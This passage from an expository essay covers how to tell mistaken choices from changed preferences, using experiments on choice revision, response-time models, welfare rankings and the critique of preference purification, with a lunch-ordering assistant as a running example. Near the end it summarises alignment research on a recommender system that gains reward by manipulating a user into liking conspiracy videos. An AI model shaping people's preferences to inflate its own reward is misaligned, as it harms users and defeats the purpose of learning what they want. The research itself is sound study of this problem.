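where X is the set of available options, I is what the person knows, F gives the probability of each consequence of choosing x, and u represents what the person wants. *Characterisation failure* means getting X or F wrong, for instance by overlooking a dish or misreading the odds. *Optimisation failure* means understanding the options correctly but not picking the best one. In principle, people could also be wrong about u. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove this about someone who understood all the consequences.

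They tested how well one can detect improvable choices by checking whether people understand their options. In the main experiment, 999 participants chose between bags of coloured tickets, such as a bag that paid $16 for certain and one that paid $30 with 50% probability. For each bag, participants filled in a table with each colour's payment and its chance of being drawn. An error in the table is evidence of characterisation failure.

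Bernheim and colleagues checked the test on a second set of tasks that involved no risk. Every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but participants sometimes had to calculate it, for example as 0.5 × $30. Since one bag always paid more, the researchers knew which choices were wrong. When participants filled in the tables before choosing, they chose the better bag 97% of the time if their tables were correct and 65% of the time if they were not. The test is informative, but it missed about a quarter of the wrong choices. Some people filled in the tables correctly and still picked the smaller payment, perhaps because they didn't trust their arithmetic and preferred the bag that required none.

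In the risky tasks, participants took the safer bag 75% of the time when their tables were correct and 67% when they contained an error. If caution about small sums came from misunderstanding the gambles, we would expect the reverse. The researchers also scaled down the odds of both options by the same factor, as in the example with the certain $10. This reduced how often participants chose the safer option by 15 percentage points when their tables were correct and by eight when they were not. Misreading the options therefore doesn't seem to explain why people break the independence axiom in this way. Optimisation failure still might, because someone can know the odds and apply a poor shortcut to them.

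Two broader tests gave contradictory answers. One treats low confidence as a sign that a choice could be improved. Participants who rated their confidence below 50 out of 100 took the safer bag only 43% of the time, compared with 78% for the rest, so this test implies that the risk-takers' choices could be improved. The other test looks for the same pattern among the objectively wrong choices in the riskless tasks. Those choices leaned similarly towards the "safe" bag, which would make caution the error. Bernheim and colleagues trust neither result. People often reported low confidence because the gamble might turn out badly, not because they doubted their decision, and much of the matching pattern came from people who thought the riskless tasks were risky.

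Bernheim and colleagues did not test revisions, but their rule for using tests of mistaken choice also applies to revisions. If a test detects a problem with a choice, the analyst should stop using that choice as evidence of what the person wants, but a choice that passes could still be improved in ways the test can't detect. Likewise, a correction is some evidence that the original choice was an error, but a choice that someone keeps has passed only one test and may still be an error.

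### Other reasons for changing an answer

Even a correction may not mean that the first choice was an error, since people may change an answer because the experimenter seems to expect it. The opposite rules were meant to control for this, and they did so fairly well in the laboratory for the six rules combined. Benjamin and colleagues object that people who read an abstract rule see a reason to follow it but no reason to break it. One remedy is to present arguments on both sides, as Slovic and Tversky did. Few of their participants revised their choices, so pressure to agree with the experimenter may not be very strong in such experiments.

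Nielsen and Rehbeck's online results are suggestive here. Participants who did worse on a test of careful reasoning changed their gambles to fit the independence rule in 36% of violations and dropped the rule in 17%. Those who did better were about equally likely to do either. This could mean that less careful reasoners defer more readily to an official-looking rule. But deference should also have led them to follow the opposite rule, and Nielsen and Rehbeck found no such relationship there. (People who changed their gambles also responded faster than those who dropped the rule, which might reflect a stronger preference.)

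People may also dislike being seen to contradict themselves. In the laboratory experiment, participants made some change in 63% of conflicts with the real rules and 67% of conflicts with the opposites. The two rates did not differ significantly, but the type of change did. This would make sense if a general discomfort with inconsistency led people to revise and the appeal of the rule determined what they revised. To reduce the discomfort, researchers can let people revisit their earlier choices without mentioning any conflict. According to Herweg and colleagues, choices in such studies generally move closer to expected utility theory, so people can reduce an inconsistency without being told about it. Nielsen and Rehbeck object that there is less reason to trust the second choice more than the first when people haven't been told about the inconsistency.

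The revision may itself be an error. Suppose the revision screen just made people answer both questions again, with a 10% chance of error on each. As before, the two answers would differ 18% of the time, so 82% of contradictory pairs would become consistent even if nobody had thought about the conflict. That is close to the 79% that Nielsen and Rehbeck found for their consistency rule. This is not a problem if the original contradiction was a slip, because nearly all the matching answers would be correct. But indifferent people's answers would also match half the time, and the experimenter would record those matches as corrected mistakes.

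A *placebo revision*, in which people reconsider choices that were already consistent, would help measure this. In the example, 18% of consistent pairs would become contradictory. If people instead left those pairs alone and changed only the contradictory ones, random answering could not explain the revisions. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not include placebo revisions because they expected the extra screens to tire people. There was some support for this concern in a version of the experiment where participants paid a dollar to make their own choices instead of following a rule. Those participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Herweg and colleagues included placebo revisions by letting people revise everything.

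The hardest possibility to exclude is that reflection creates a new preference. Someone who had no firm view about two gambles may form one while studying the revision screen, just as choosing between two items seems to make people like the chosen one slightly more. The original choice would then not have been an error, because there was no preference for it to depart from. Nielsen and Rehbeck partly address this by asking about the rules before people choose any gambles, so at least the wish to follow the rule was there before the conflict. But people may want to follow a rule without yet having a preference between two particular gambles. A better control would be to return weeks later with similar problems and no reminder of the rule. If people had gone back to their old choices, the revision would look more like a passing effect of the screen. If they hadn't, the new preference would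 at least be stable, although it might still be new. (Whether a preference formed in this way should count for more than the original one is a separate question.)

When the assistant asks Ruth to revise an old order, her tastes may have changed since she placed it. These experiments mostly avoid this problem because their participants reconsidered within an hour or two. Suppose Ruth went off lentils last month. If the assistant shows her an earlier order of lentil soup and asks what she would choose, she will change it to noodles. Under the experimenters' rule, the soup would count as an error, even though she wanted it that day. It would be better to show her each order soon after she places it, while her tastes are still the same. For older orders, the assistant should ask whether she was happy with the soup at the time, allowing that she may remember it less fondly now.

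## What response times add

Besides asking Ruth to reconsider an order, the assistant could record how long she took to place it. People tend to decide more slowly when two options are close in value, so response time is evidence of how strong a preference is. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, found this in choices about gambles, delayed payments and sharing money with a stranger. In all three, people were slowest when their choices as a whole implied they were nearly indifferent.

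Speed can therefore help rank people who all make the same choice. In one experiment, 61 people began with the same gamble, an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50, and 44 turned it down. Those who refused faster tended to show a stronger dislike of losses across their full set of 30 choices (a rank correlation of 0.43). Chabris and colleagues used response times alone to estimate how much people discount delayed money, and got nearly the same rates as they did from choices.

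### A stronger preference or a more careful choice

In the *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists use to explain both choices and their timing, a person gathers evidence about two options until it favours one of them strongly enough. After τ seconds, Ruth's evidence in favour of soup is

E(τ) = Δ·τ + B(τ), where Δ = u(soup) − u(noodles)

and B(τ) is random noise with no tendency in either direction. She chooses soup if E reaches a limit a, and noodles if it reaches −a first. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the resulting choice probability and average decision time:

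P(soup) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2aΔ)]

average time = a · tanh(aΔ) / Δ

The choice probability is the same as under noisy rationality with β = 2a. The average time is longest when the two dishes are equally good and falls as the difference between them grows.

If Ruth used to choose soup 70% of the time and now chooses it 90% of the time, we can't tell from her choices whether she likes soup more or chooses more carefully. In this model, if she likes soup more (Δ has grown), her average decision time falls by 23%. If she chooses more carefully (a has grown), she waits for much more evidence before choosing, and her average time rises about fivefold.

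This works only because the model holds the amount of noise fixed. If the noise and the limit a both shrank in the same proportion, perhaps because Ruth had fewer distractions but also less patience, her choices and response times would be exactly the same as if she had come to like soup more.

### When the most frequent choice is not the preferred one

The drift-diffusion model assumes a particular kind of noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, in *Time will tell*, ask what response times can show when the analyst doesn't know what form the noise takes. They suppose that on each occasion a person acts on a noisy utility difference,

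v = u(noodles) − u(soup) + noise

where the noise averages zero. Ruth chooses noodles if v is positive and soup if it is negative. Her response time depends only on the size of v, and the larger v is in either direction, the faster she chooses.

Choice shares alone don't show which dish has the higher utility. Suppose noodles are better by 2 at 60% of lunches and soup is better by 5 at the other 40%. Ruth chooses noodles more often, but soup is better on average, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8. The usual models exclude such cases by assuming that the noise is symmetric. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer give an example where asymmetry arises naturally. A person chooses between £1 for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of £20, and their attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next. They take the certain payment 60% of the time, although the gamble has the higher average utility.

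Response times help because strong preferences produce fast choices. In the lunch example, Ruth would order soup quickly on the days she wanted it and hesitate over the noodles. The table shows two possible records of 100 lunches with the same totals.

| Orders so far (noodles, soup) | Within 2 seconds | Within 4 seconds | Within 8 seconds | In total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record with similar speeds | 15, 8 | 35, 20 | 52, 33 | 60, 40 |
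| Record with fast soup orders | 8, 25 | 30, 36 | 50, 40 | 60, 40 |

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer prove that Ruth's utility for noodles is at least as high as for soup if noodles are never behind in this count, whatever the time limit. In symbols, let p be the share of noodle orders, and let F be the share of a dish's orders that she has placed by time t. The condition is

F_soup(t) ≤ [p / (1−p)] · F_noodles(t) for every t

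The proof relies on the fact that a time limit corresponds to a minimum size of v. If noodles are never behind, v is at least as likely to exceed any size s in favour of noodles as in favour of soup. The average utility difference therefore can't be negative, because

u(noodles) − u(soup) = ∫ [P(v > s) − P(v < −s)] ds, over all s from 0 upwards

The record with similar speeds meets the condition, at least at the times in the table. The record with fast soup orders does not, so the analyst should not conclude that Ruth prefers noodles. The analyst can't conclude that she prefers soup either, because the condition can never show a preference for the less frequent choice, which is always behind in the final totals. For the same reason, the analyst can use the condition to avoid the wrong answer in the example of the £20 gamble, but not to find the right one.

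The theorem also doesn't specify what the noise is. If v varies because Ruth misjudges the dishes, some of her orders are choice errors. If it varies because her tastes fluctuate, she got what she wanted every time, and u is just an average of those tastes. Response times are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, and the method needs the normative assumption that people choose whichever option seems better at the moment.

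### How well it predicts

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also predict choices that someone has never made. Suppose Ruth picks curry over salad 80% of the time and pie over salad 80% of the time, but has never had to choose between curry and pie. With symmetric noise, v exceeds the true utility difference half the time. These are her fastest choices of curry, and they make up 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of the times she picks it. The same percentage applies to pie. If she made the fastest 62.5% of her curry choices within three seconds and the fastest 62.5% of her pie choices within five, she prefers curry to salad by more than she prefers pie to salad, so she should prefer curry to pie.

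The published version of *Time will tell* applied this method to an existing data set on snack choices and predicted 80.7% of new choices correctly. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, then tried it on two data sets in which people had chosen repeatedly between lotteries. It correctly predicted 76% of new choices in one and 72% in the other, while standard models of risk aversion predicted at most 60% and 59%.

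The comparison doesn't isolate the value of response times, though, because the standard models had to explain all of a person's choices with one simple utility curve, while the new method could rank the lotteries in any order. When the researchers predicted how often people would choose each lottery, which required a stronger assumption about the noise, one of the standard models did better in each data set. The method also needs many repetitions of each choice, and one experiment involved 960 choices per person.

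*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) extends the approach to choices that a default option distorts. People swayed by a default should be close to indifferent and therefore slow to choose, so response times can help estimate how many people truly prefer each option. The analyst has to assume that defaults in opposite directions would sway an indifferent person equally. Benkert and colleagues tested the method on an experiment that also included a version without a default, and report that their predictions were very accurate. The method estimates shares of a population, so it wouldn't show whether a default had swayed Ruth.

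### Training reward models on response times

Machine-learning researchers have started to use response times because a single comparison contains so little information. In the drift-diffusion model,

u(soup) − u(noodles) = a · [P(soup) − P(noodles)] / average time

Response times help most when someone nearly always makes the same choice. If Ruth picks soup 99% of the time, an analyst learns little about how much she prefers it from seeing her order it again, but can still learn from how quickly she chooses. An analyst can use the formulas of Sawarni and colleagues to calculate how many choices are needed for a given accuracy when a person faces the same pair repeatedly and a is known. Adding response times reduces that number by about 11% if the person picks the better option 70% of the time, by half at 90%, and by about nine-tenths at 99%.

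According to Sawarni and colleagues, Li and colleagues found in 2024 that response times make learning substantially more efficient when an algorithm chooses which comparisons to show. Sawarni and colleagues' method works with comparisons that arrive in no particular order, and with neural networks as well as simple reward functions. It starts with rough estimates of the rewards and typical response times, then corrects them so that small timing errors have very little effect. It consistently outperformed learning from choices alone, including in a task with images, but the benchmarks were synthetic or semi-synthetic, so they are weaker evidence of how well it would work with real users.

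*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) concerns models that adapt to new people from examples in their input, without further training. It proves that such a model can't adapt correctly to every unfamiliar reward function from choices alone, but can if the examples also include response times. The proof assumes that several people with the same reward function judge the examples and they all follow the drift-diffusion model.

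### Slow reversals and fast new choices

Konovalov and Krajbich tested whether slow choices are more likely to be reversed. In two of their experiments, people answered the same questions twice. For delayed payments, the median time for a first choice was 1.36 seconds if the person later reversed it and 1.17 seconds if they repeated it. For gambles, the figures were 2.36 and 1.40 seconds. Since people answered both times during the same experiment, most of these reversals probably came from near-indifference rather than changed tastes.

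So if Ruth hesitated over the soup one week and over the noodles the next, she is probably close to indifferent. If she ordered soup quickly for months and has ordered noodles quickly ever since, her preference has more likely changed. The second conclusion is an inference from the models, and Konovalov and Krajbich's experiments were not designed to test it. Her speed is also evidence only against near-indifference. Ruth would order noodles just as quickly if she believed the rumour about peanuts, had learned that noodles were nicer, or always wanted them after swimming.

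How quickly she ordered around the time of the switch might help show whether her taste changed or she heard a rumour. If she went off lentils gradually, she should have been nearly indifferent for a while, taking longer to order before speeding up again. A rumour could make her switch without this slowdown. Nobody should rely on this pattern until someone has tested it, because a sudden change of taste would look the same as the rumour.

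A slow reversal also doesn't show which of the two choices was the mistake. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, choosing the worse of two dishes takes as long on average as choosing the better one. But Konovalov and Krajbich found that choices that conflicted with a person's estimated preferences were slower, even after allowing for how close the options were. They suggest this could be because the same question can be harder on some attempts than on others, or because people start out leaning towards the kind of option they usually prefer.

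A single fast choice is weak evidence of a strong preference. Konovalov and Krajbich found that fast choices occur at any strength of preference, while very slow ones occur almost only near indifference. In the drift-diffusion model, someone who picks the better dish 90% of the time decides only 27% faster on average than someone who is indifferent, and individual times vary far more than that. Even if the assistant knew Ruth's limit a, it would need about 36 lunches, or most of a year at one lunch a week, for this difference to reach twice its standard error.

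### A check from the revision experiment

Nielsen and Rehbeck let online participants resolve conflicts between the independence rule and their own choices, and recorded their response times. Participants who changed their gambles to fit the rule took 28 seconds on average to make their first click, while those who dropped the rule took 41. The faster clicks might reflect a stronger preference, and the slower ones might reflect near-indifference or confusion.

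But participants who left the conflict unresolved took only 27 seconds. They may have felt strongly about keeping both the rule and their choices, or they may have clicked through without thinking. Treating speed as a measure of only strength of preference would rule out the second explanation. Nielsen and Rehbeck stress that their evidence is correlational, and suggest that people who quickly changed their gambles may have had little confidence in their original choices. One participant wrote that they switched the choices they had found hardest to make.

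### Slips, habits and interruptions

Quick slips are the most serious problem, because they look like strong preferences. Suppose, as before, that Ruth slightly prefers noodles, but at one lunch in five she taps the top item, soup, without looking. Over 100 lunches, she quickly taps soup at 20, and at the other 80 she reads the menu and chooses soup 36 times and noodles 44 times. If she takes equally long to choose either dish after reading the menu, soup choices outnumber noodle choices within any time limit. The condition from *Time will tell* would therefore imply that she prefers soup. The theorem is valid, but it assumes that every choice comes from comparing the options, and the taps don't. The paper acknowledges that impulsive tendencies are a complication.

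The assistant could ignore any order that Ruth places faster than she could read the menu. In this example, that leaves 36 soups and 44 noodles, which gives the right answer. But this rule would also discard orders from days when she had decided what she wanted before opening the app.

Habit causes a similar problem. After 70 bowls of soup, Ruth may order another within a second even if she has started to like lentils less. People also get faster with practice, so her noodle orders may speed up after the switch even if she likes noodles no more than before. Comparing her speed on noodle orders with her speed on other choices in the same weeks would help correct for this.

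Interruptions make choices look harder than they were. If Ruth's phone rings while the menu is open, she can take five minutes to choose even when her preference is clear. Konovalov and Krajbich got their best estimates from the slowest tenth of each person's choices, but their participants were in a laboratory. In a lunch app, the slowest tenth might be mostly choices interrupted by phone calls. A slow choice can also reflect careful thought, especially when the decision is more complicated than the ones they studied, which usually took one to three seconds.

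People also differ in how fast they read, think and tap. If Ruth takes five seconds and a colleague takes ten, Ruth may have a stronger preference, or she may just tap faster. Fitting a separate model to each person avoids such comparisons but needs a lot of data. When Konovalov and Krajbich tried this with the choices about delayed payments, they had to exclude 16 of 39 people because the model couldn't produce usable estimates for them. Comparing Ruth only with herself can also mislead. If an app update moves the noodles to the top of the menu, she may order them faster without liking them any more than before.

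## Acting when the explanation is uncertain

Suppose Ruth has ordered soup for months but today taps noodles, ten minutes before the kitchen closes. The assistant should correct the order if she tapped noodles by mistake, but do as she asks if she has come to prefer them. Most methods that could distinguish these cases need repeated questions or a long record, so the assistant probably can't use them before the kitchen closes.

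The assistant can still act sensibly by comparing the costs of being wrong. Suppose that following a mistaken order costs Ruth 1, because she gets a dish she likes less. Overriding a real change costs her 3, because she gets the wrong dish after asking for the right one. If p is the probability that the order was a mistake, following it costs p on average and overriding it costs 3(1 − p). Overriding is better only if

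3(1 − p) < p, which means p > 0.75

In general, the threshold for overriding a choice is the harm from wrongly overriding it divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from wrongly following it. If Ruth had tapped "buy" on a non-refundable flight, following a mistaken tap might do 100 units of harm. Holding back a flight she wanted might do only 3, since she could book it an hour later. The assistant should then hold back the order whenever p, the probability that the tap was a mistake, is above 3/103, or about 3%.

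It could also ask her. Suppose the annoyance of being asked counts as a loss of 0.2, and Ruth's answer settles the matter. The last column of the table shows the results if she answers wrongly one time in ten, perhaps because she taps "yes" without reading.

| Probability of a mistake | Follow | Override | Ask | Ask, with one answer in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 2.70 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
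| 25% | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 84% | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

With reliable answers, asking is the best option when p is between 20% and 93%. With unreliable answers, this range shrinks to 42–89%. If a question cost more than 0.75, asking would never be worthwhile.

To estimate p, the assistant needs to know how often Ruth slips and how often her taste changes. Suppose she slips at 5% of lunches and her taste changes before 1% of them. After a long run of soup, the probability that her first order of noodles is a slip is

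(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 84%

so the assistant should ask. If she orders noodles again the following week, the chance that this second order is a mistake is only about 20%, because two independent slips in a row are much less likely than one lasting change. The assistant might as well follow it. (If an app update has moved the buttons, the slips are not independent and a second order proves much less.)

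The case for overriding a person's latest choice is weaker when the record is shorter. In the earlier example, 18% of answers reversed between two sessions, and half of those reversals involved a real change. In the other half, the slip was as likely to be in the older answer as in the newer one, so the newer answer was a mistake in only about a quarter of the reversals.

The question also has to account for the possible explanations. If Ruth believes the peanut rumour, she will confirm that she meant to order noodles, so the assistant should correct the rumour when it asks.

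A policymaker can make the same calculation for a whole population. If 60% of the people who buy a product are making a mistake, a ban does an average harm of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 per buyer, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for leaving them alone. A confirmation step or a cooling-off period does roughly what the assistant's question does. But the losses of 3 and 1 are normative assumptions that can't be inferred from people's purchases.

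### Ranking only what the choices agree on

Some economists try to avoid estimating p at all. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that a planner should respect people's choices where they agree and leave the rest undecided. Under their rule, option x ranks above option y, written x P* y, if

the person never chooses y when x is available, in any admissible situation

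A situation consists of a menu and an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the decision that may affect the choice but that the planner does not count as part of what the person gets. Examples are the time of choosing, the default option and the order of the list. Bernheim and Rangel suggest identifying such conditions by imagining that the planner chooses for the person. A red car would still be red, so colour belongs to the option. But a car "chosen by Ruth on Thursday" would become a car chosen by the planner, so the time of choosing is an ancillary condition. Hunger is not an ancillary condition, because it affects what the meal is like whoever orders it.

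They prove that P* never ranks options in a cycle, however inconsistent the choices are. If the person has chosen an option from a menu in any admissible situation, P* ranks nothing else on that menu above it. Any other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs of options.

P* can still leave nearly all options unranked. In the earlier record of 100 lunches, Ruth chose each of the five dishes at least once while the other four were available, so P* ranks none of them above any other, even though she chose soup 70 times and curry only once.

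Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule approaches the standard one as every choice gets closer to the best option under a fixed utility function. The theorem doesn't cover large mistakes, even rare ones, such as one curry in 100 lunches.

Changed preferences can also prevent P* from ranking options. When a person faces the same menus under every ancillary condition and has a utility function for each, P* ranks one option above another only if all of these "selves" agree. If the conditions are dates and Ruth stopped liking soup in March, her February tastes could block any ranking of noodles above soup indefinitely. The planner could avoid this by treating soup in February and soup in April as different options, but then her February orders would provide no information about April, even if her tastes had stayed the same. As Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge, describing options in enough detail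 removes every conflict but leaves the planner with almost no guidance.

### Who decides which choices are admissible

P* ranks more options when the analyst excludes some choices. If the curry was at the top of the screen and Ruth tapped it without looking, excluding that choice could place curry below the other four dishes. Bernheim and Rangel recommend excluding a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right. The visitors know which side British traffic drives on but are not attending to it, so the analyst should not infer that they wanted to be hit. Evidence could come from a simple test of what the person knew, or even from a brain scan. Bernheim and Lucia later tested what participants knew by asking them to fill in tables of colours and payments.

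On this approach, a *mistake* is a choice that the analyst has reason to suspect and that conflicts with choices they have no reason to suspect. This covers careless taps and the peanut rumour, but not temptation. Ruth understands the menu both when she orders a salad on Thursday for the following Tuesday and when she switches to a pie that Tuesday. Some people would trust Thursday's order because temptation was far away, while others would trust Tuesday's because only then could she appreciate the pie. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the choices can't settle which order to trust, and by default their rule leaves the salad and the pie unranked.

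Asking Ruth which of the two orders should count does not settle the question, because she has to answer at some particular time. If she answers on Thursday, she is again choosing at a distance from the pie, and the quality of choices made at a distance is what is in dispute. Bernheim and Rangel add that giving her answer priority is itself a judgement. One could ask her to choose whether it should have priority, then whether that choice should, and so on with no natural stopping point.

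Excluding some choices from the evidence can decide the whole question of what a person wants. Bernheim and Rangel consider people with a present bias who divide their spending over many periods. Suppose we exclude choices made step by step and keep only those in which the person commits to a full plan at once. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the only optimal plan is then the one the person would choose at the very first moment. Later choices can't overrule it because nobody can choose their past spending, so those choices never compare complete plans. The exclusion looks reasonable, but it gives complete authority to what the person wanted at the start.

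The analyst and the designer of an assistant therefore both have a good deal of power. Bernheim and Rangel suggest stating each exclusion openly and checking how much the conclusions depend on it, which would let Ruth or anyone else object to a particular exclusion.

### Is there a true preference to recover?

In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who owned a coffee mug and could sell it valued it at a median of $7.12. Students who chose between receiving a mug and receiving money valued it at a median of $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so the difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

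In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that such questions always have an answer. They criticise what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls *preference purification*, which treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Thaler and Sunstein, for example, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach implies a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that neither psychology nor philosophy gives us reason to believe such an agent exists.

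Their main example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limits of attention, information, reasoning or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be. But there may be no formula for weighing health against enjoyment, and then he can't work out which is better, even with perfect reasoning. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. If even SuperReasoner's choice depends on the display, the cafeteria manager can't use that choice to find out what Joe "really" prefers.

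Infante and colleagues argue against equating the rational agent with the slow, reflective part of the mind, which many psychologists distinguish from the fast, automatic part. The reflective part, they say, evolved later and seems mainly to support the automatic part. There is no obvious reason why it should have a complete set of preferences of its own.

Hausman has a better reply. He agrees that people have no inner rational agent but denies that purification needs one. Suppose someone cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for her, and regrets each one. We can say that she would skip the binges if she were rational, without supposing that any part of her mind has already worked this out. The purified preference is the one that fits best with the rest of her attitudes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's rejoinder, *On the Econ within* (2016), acknowledges that Hausman does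 not fully endorse the approach they criticise. His reply works well when a person's other attitudes all favour the same choice, as in the sugar example, but less well for the mug, because the students could become consistent by changing either valuation.

A different defence is to give up the search for true preferences. Bernheim and Rangel base their ranking on choices themselves and make no claim about what lies behind them. Thoma (2021) argues in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that their framework can withstand Sugden's criticism if we rethink what such measures of welfare are for. This defence seems right within its limits, but the framework avoids the problem by leaving the cake and the fruit unranked, which gives the cafeteria manager no help in deciding which to put at the front.

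The critique also doesn't apply to every mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when they choose an expensive electricity tariff over a cheaper one for an identical supply. Ruth's careless taps and false beliefs about peanuts seem similar. The assistant should be more cautious when her choice depends only on how the screen presents the dishes. She may then have no preference that either a correction or a change could reveal, and the probability p in the calculation above would have no true value to estimate.

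### Changes that people endorse

People sometimes regret what they have come to want, which complicates our assumption so far that the assistant should defer to any real change of preference. Suppose Ruth becomes a vegetarian after thinking about it for a year and is glad of the change, while her colleague gradually develops a craving for crisps that he wishes he didn't have. Both may have new utility functions.

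In *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences?*, Ferreira calls preferences that people identify with *reflexive*. He argues that someone who acts on a change in preference that they endorse is not making a mistake, even though no fixed utility function fits their choices over time. If people reject the preferences behind their choices, he counts those choices as mistakes by their own judgement. This differs from the definition used here, since a person can have a preference when choosing and still wish they did not. Ferreira suggests using *second-order preferences*, or preferences about preferences, to refine rankings like P*.

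The assistant could ask the colleague whether he wants help avoiding crisps. His answer would be useful, but it would depend on when the assistant asked, so Bernheim and Rangel's objection to letting Ruth choose between her own orders applies too. People may also endorse a taste because they have grown used to it.

Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2020), in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, try to detect endorsed changes from choices alone. They call a change *deliberate* if the person knows what triggered it and considers the new behaviour better than the old. In their model, each option is a set of attributes, and only some attributes matter to the person at a given time. If M_t is the set of attributes that matter in period t, then

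the person prefers x to y in period t if x ∩ M_t ranks above y ∩ M_t

M_t can change over time, although the ranking of sets of attributes never does. When people become aware of certain attributes, they can decide whether those attributes should matter from then on. They choose the best set they can reach according to a *meta-preference*, which might reflect their moral values.

Suppose an employer compares job candidates by education, experience and race, and tends to favour candidates who aren't Black. She realises that she is discriminating, disapproves of it, and stops taking race into account. Some of her hiring decisions reverse, although she ranks education and experience as before.

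Choices could refute this model, unlike one in which tastes can change in any way. The employer's choices can differ between two periods only if different attributes matter in each. But the model also requires consistent choices within each period, so one careless decision could refute it even if the person had changed her preferences deliberately. It also assumes that the analyst sees what the person would choose from every possible menu in every period, and even three attributes give seven possible candidates and 127 menus. The model is therefore better as an account of what a deliberate change is than as a practical test for one.

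### When the assistant changes what the person wants

All of these approaches treat a preference as something the assistant finds. But an assistant that chooses what people eat, read or watch can also change what they like. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by giving the person a *cognitive state* θ, which determines how they evaluate what the system does. If the system takes action a in situation s, and the next situation is s′, the person's reward is

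R_θ(s, a, s′)

and the system's action affects the chances of both the next situation and the next cognitive state:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

θ covers beliefs, moods and biases as well as preferences, so a change in θ is not always a preference change in the sense used here. Carroll and colleagues think that changes in belief generally shouldn't count as changes in the reward function, but point out that current methods of learning rewards mix them together.

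Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. A recommendation system wrongly infers from one accidental click that he does, and shows him a conspiracy video, which he evaluates at −100. The video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he evaluates each later one at +100. Over ten steps, the videos total −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 by his evaluations at the time, but −1,000 by his original standards. Doing nothing would be worth 0 by those original standards.

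The system's inference that Bob likes conspiracy videos was false when the system made it, but it became true one step later. Researchers could confirm this with the methods in earlier sections. Bob would give the same answer if they asked him twice in one session, he would probably answer quickly, and he would keep his choice if they invited him to reconsider. They would be right to conclude that his preference had changed, but none of these methods would show that the system had caused the change. To find that out, they would need to compare him with similar people whom the system had left alone. Carroll and colleagues define influence this way, as the difference between how a person's evaluations develop with the system and how they would develop if it did nothing.

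Even without the accidental click, a system that maximises Bob's evaluations at each step has an incentive to convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person at each step | favours making the person easier to please |
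| Final reward | the person at the end | ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | the person at the start | can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | the person as they would have become without the system | gives up on helping them improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person at each step, with no influence allowed | may leave little for the system to do |
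| Myopic reward | the person now, looking one step ahead | can still favour harmful influence, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | one version of the person that somebody judges to be correct | somebody has to make that judgement |
| ParetoUD | every version that the person could become | often permits only inaction |

Using Bob's initial preferences, which seems the safest way to prevent manipulation, protects him only if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them when the system learns his preferences, the best policy under this objective is to keep showing him the videos, and to convert him back if he later recovers by chance. The objective can even drive people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would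 hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate each step at −10.

Planning only one step ahead removes the system's incentive to convert Bob, but it creates other incentives. For example, clickbait gives people a small reward now but makes them trust the recommendations less later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is safe in general.

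The last objective in the table is the most cautious. It lets the system act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as the system doing nothing. Like P*, it requires agreement among a person's selves, and it has the same weakness. In Bob's case the two versions disagree, so the only permitted policy is to do nothing.

These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The system in them is given every reward function and how each one changes, so even a perfect method for separating errors from preference changes would leave the assistant to decide whose evaluation should count. That decision can't be derived from the mathematics either. If we replaced the conspiracy videos with swimming lessons that someone dreads and then comes to love, the numbers could be exactly the same, yet many people would approve of the influence.

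Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. A modest precaution for Ruth's lunches is to keep offering both dishes after she seems to have switched. If the assistant starts ordering noodles automatically after one careless tap, it may teach her to like them and then treat her next order as proof that it interpreted the tap correctly.

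### Scoring an assistant

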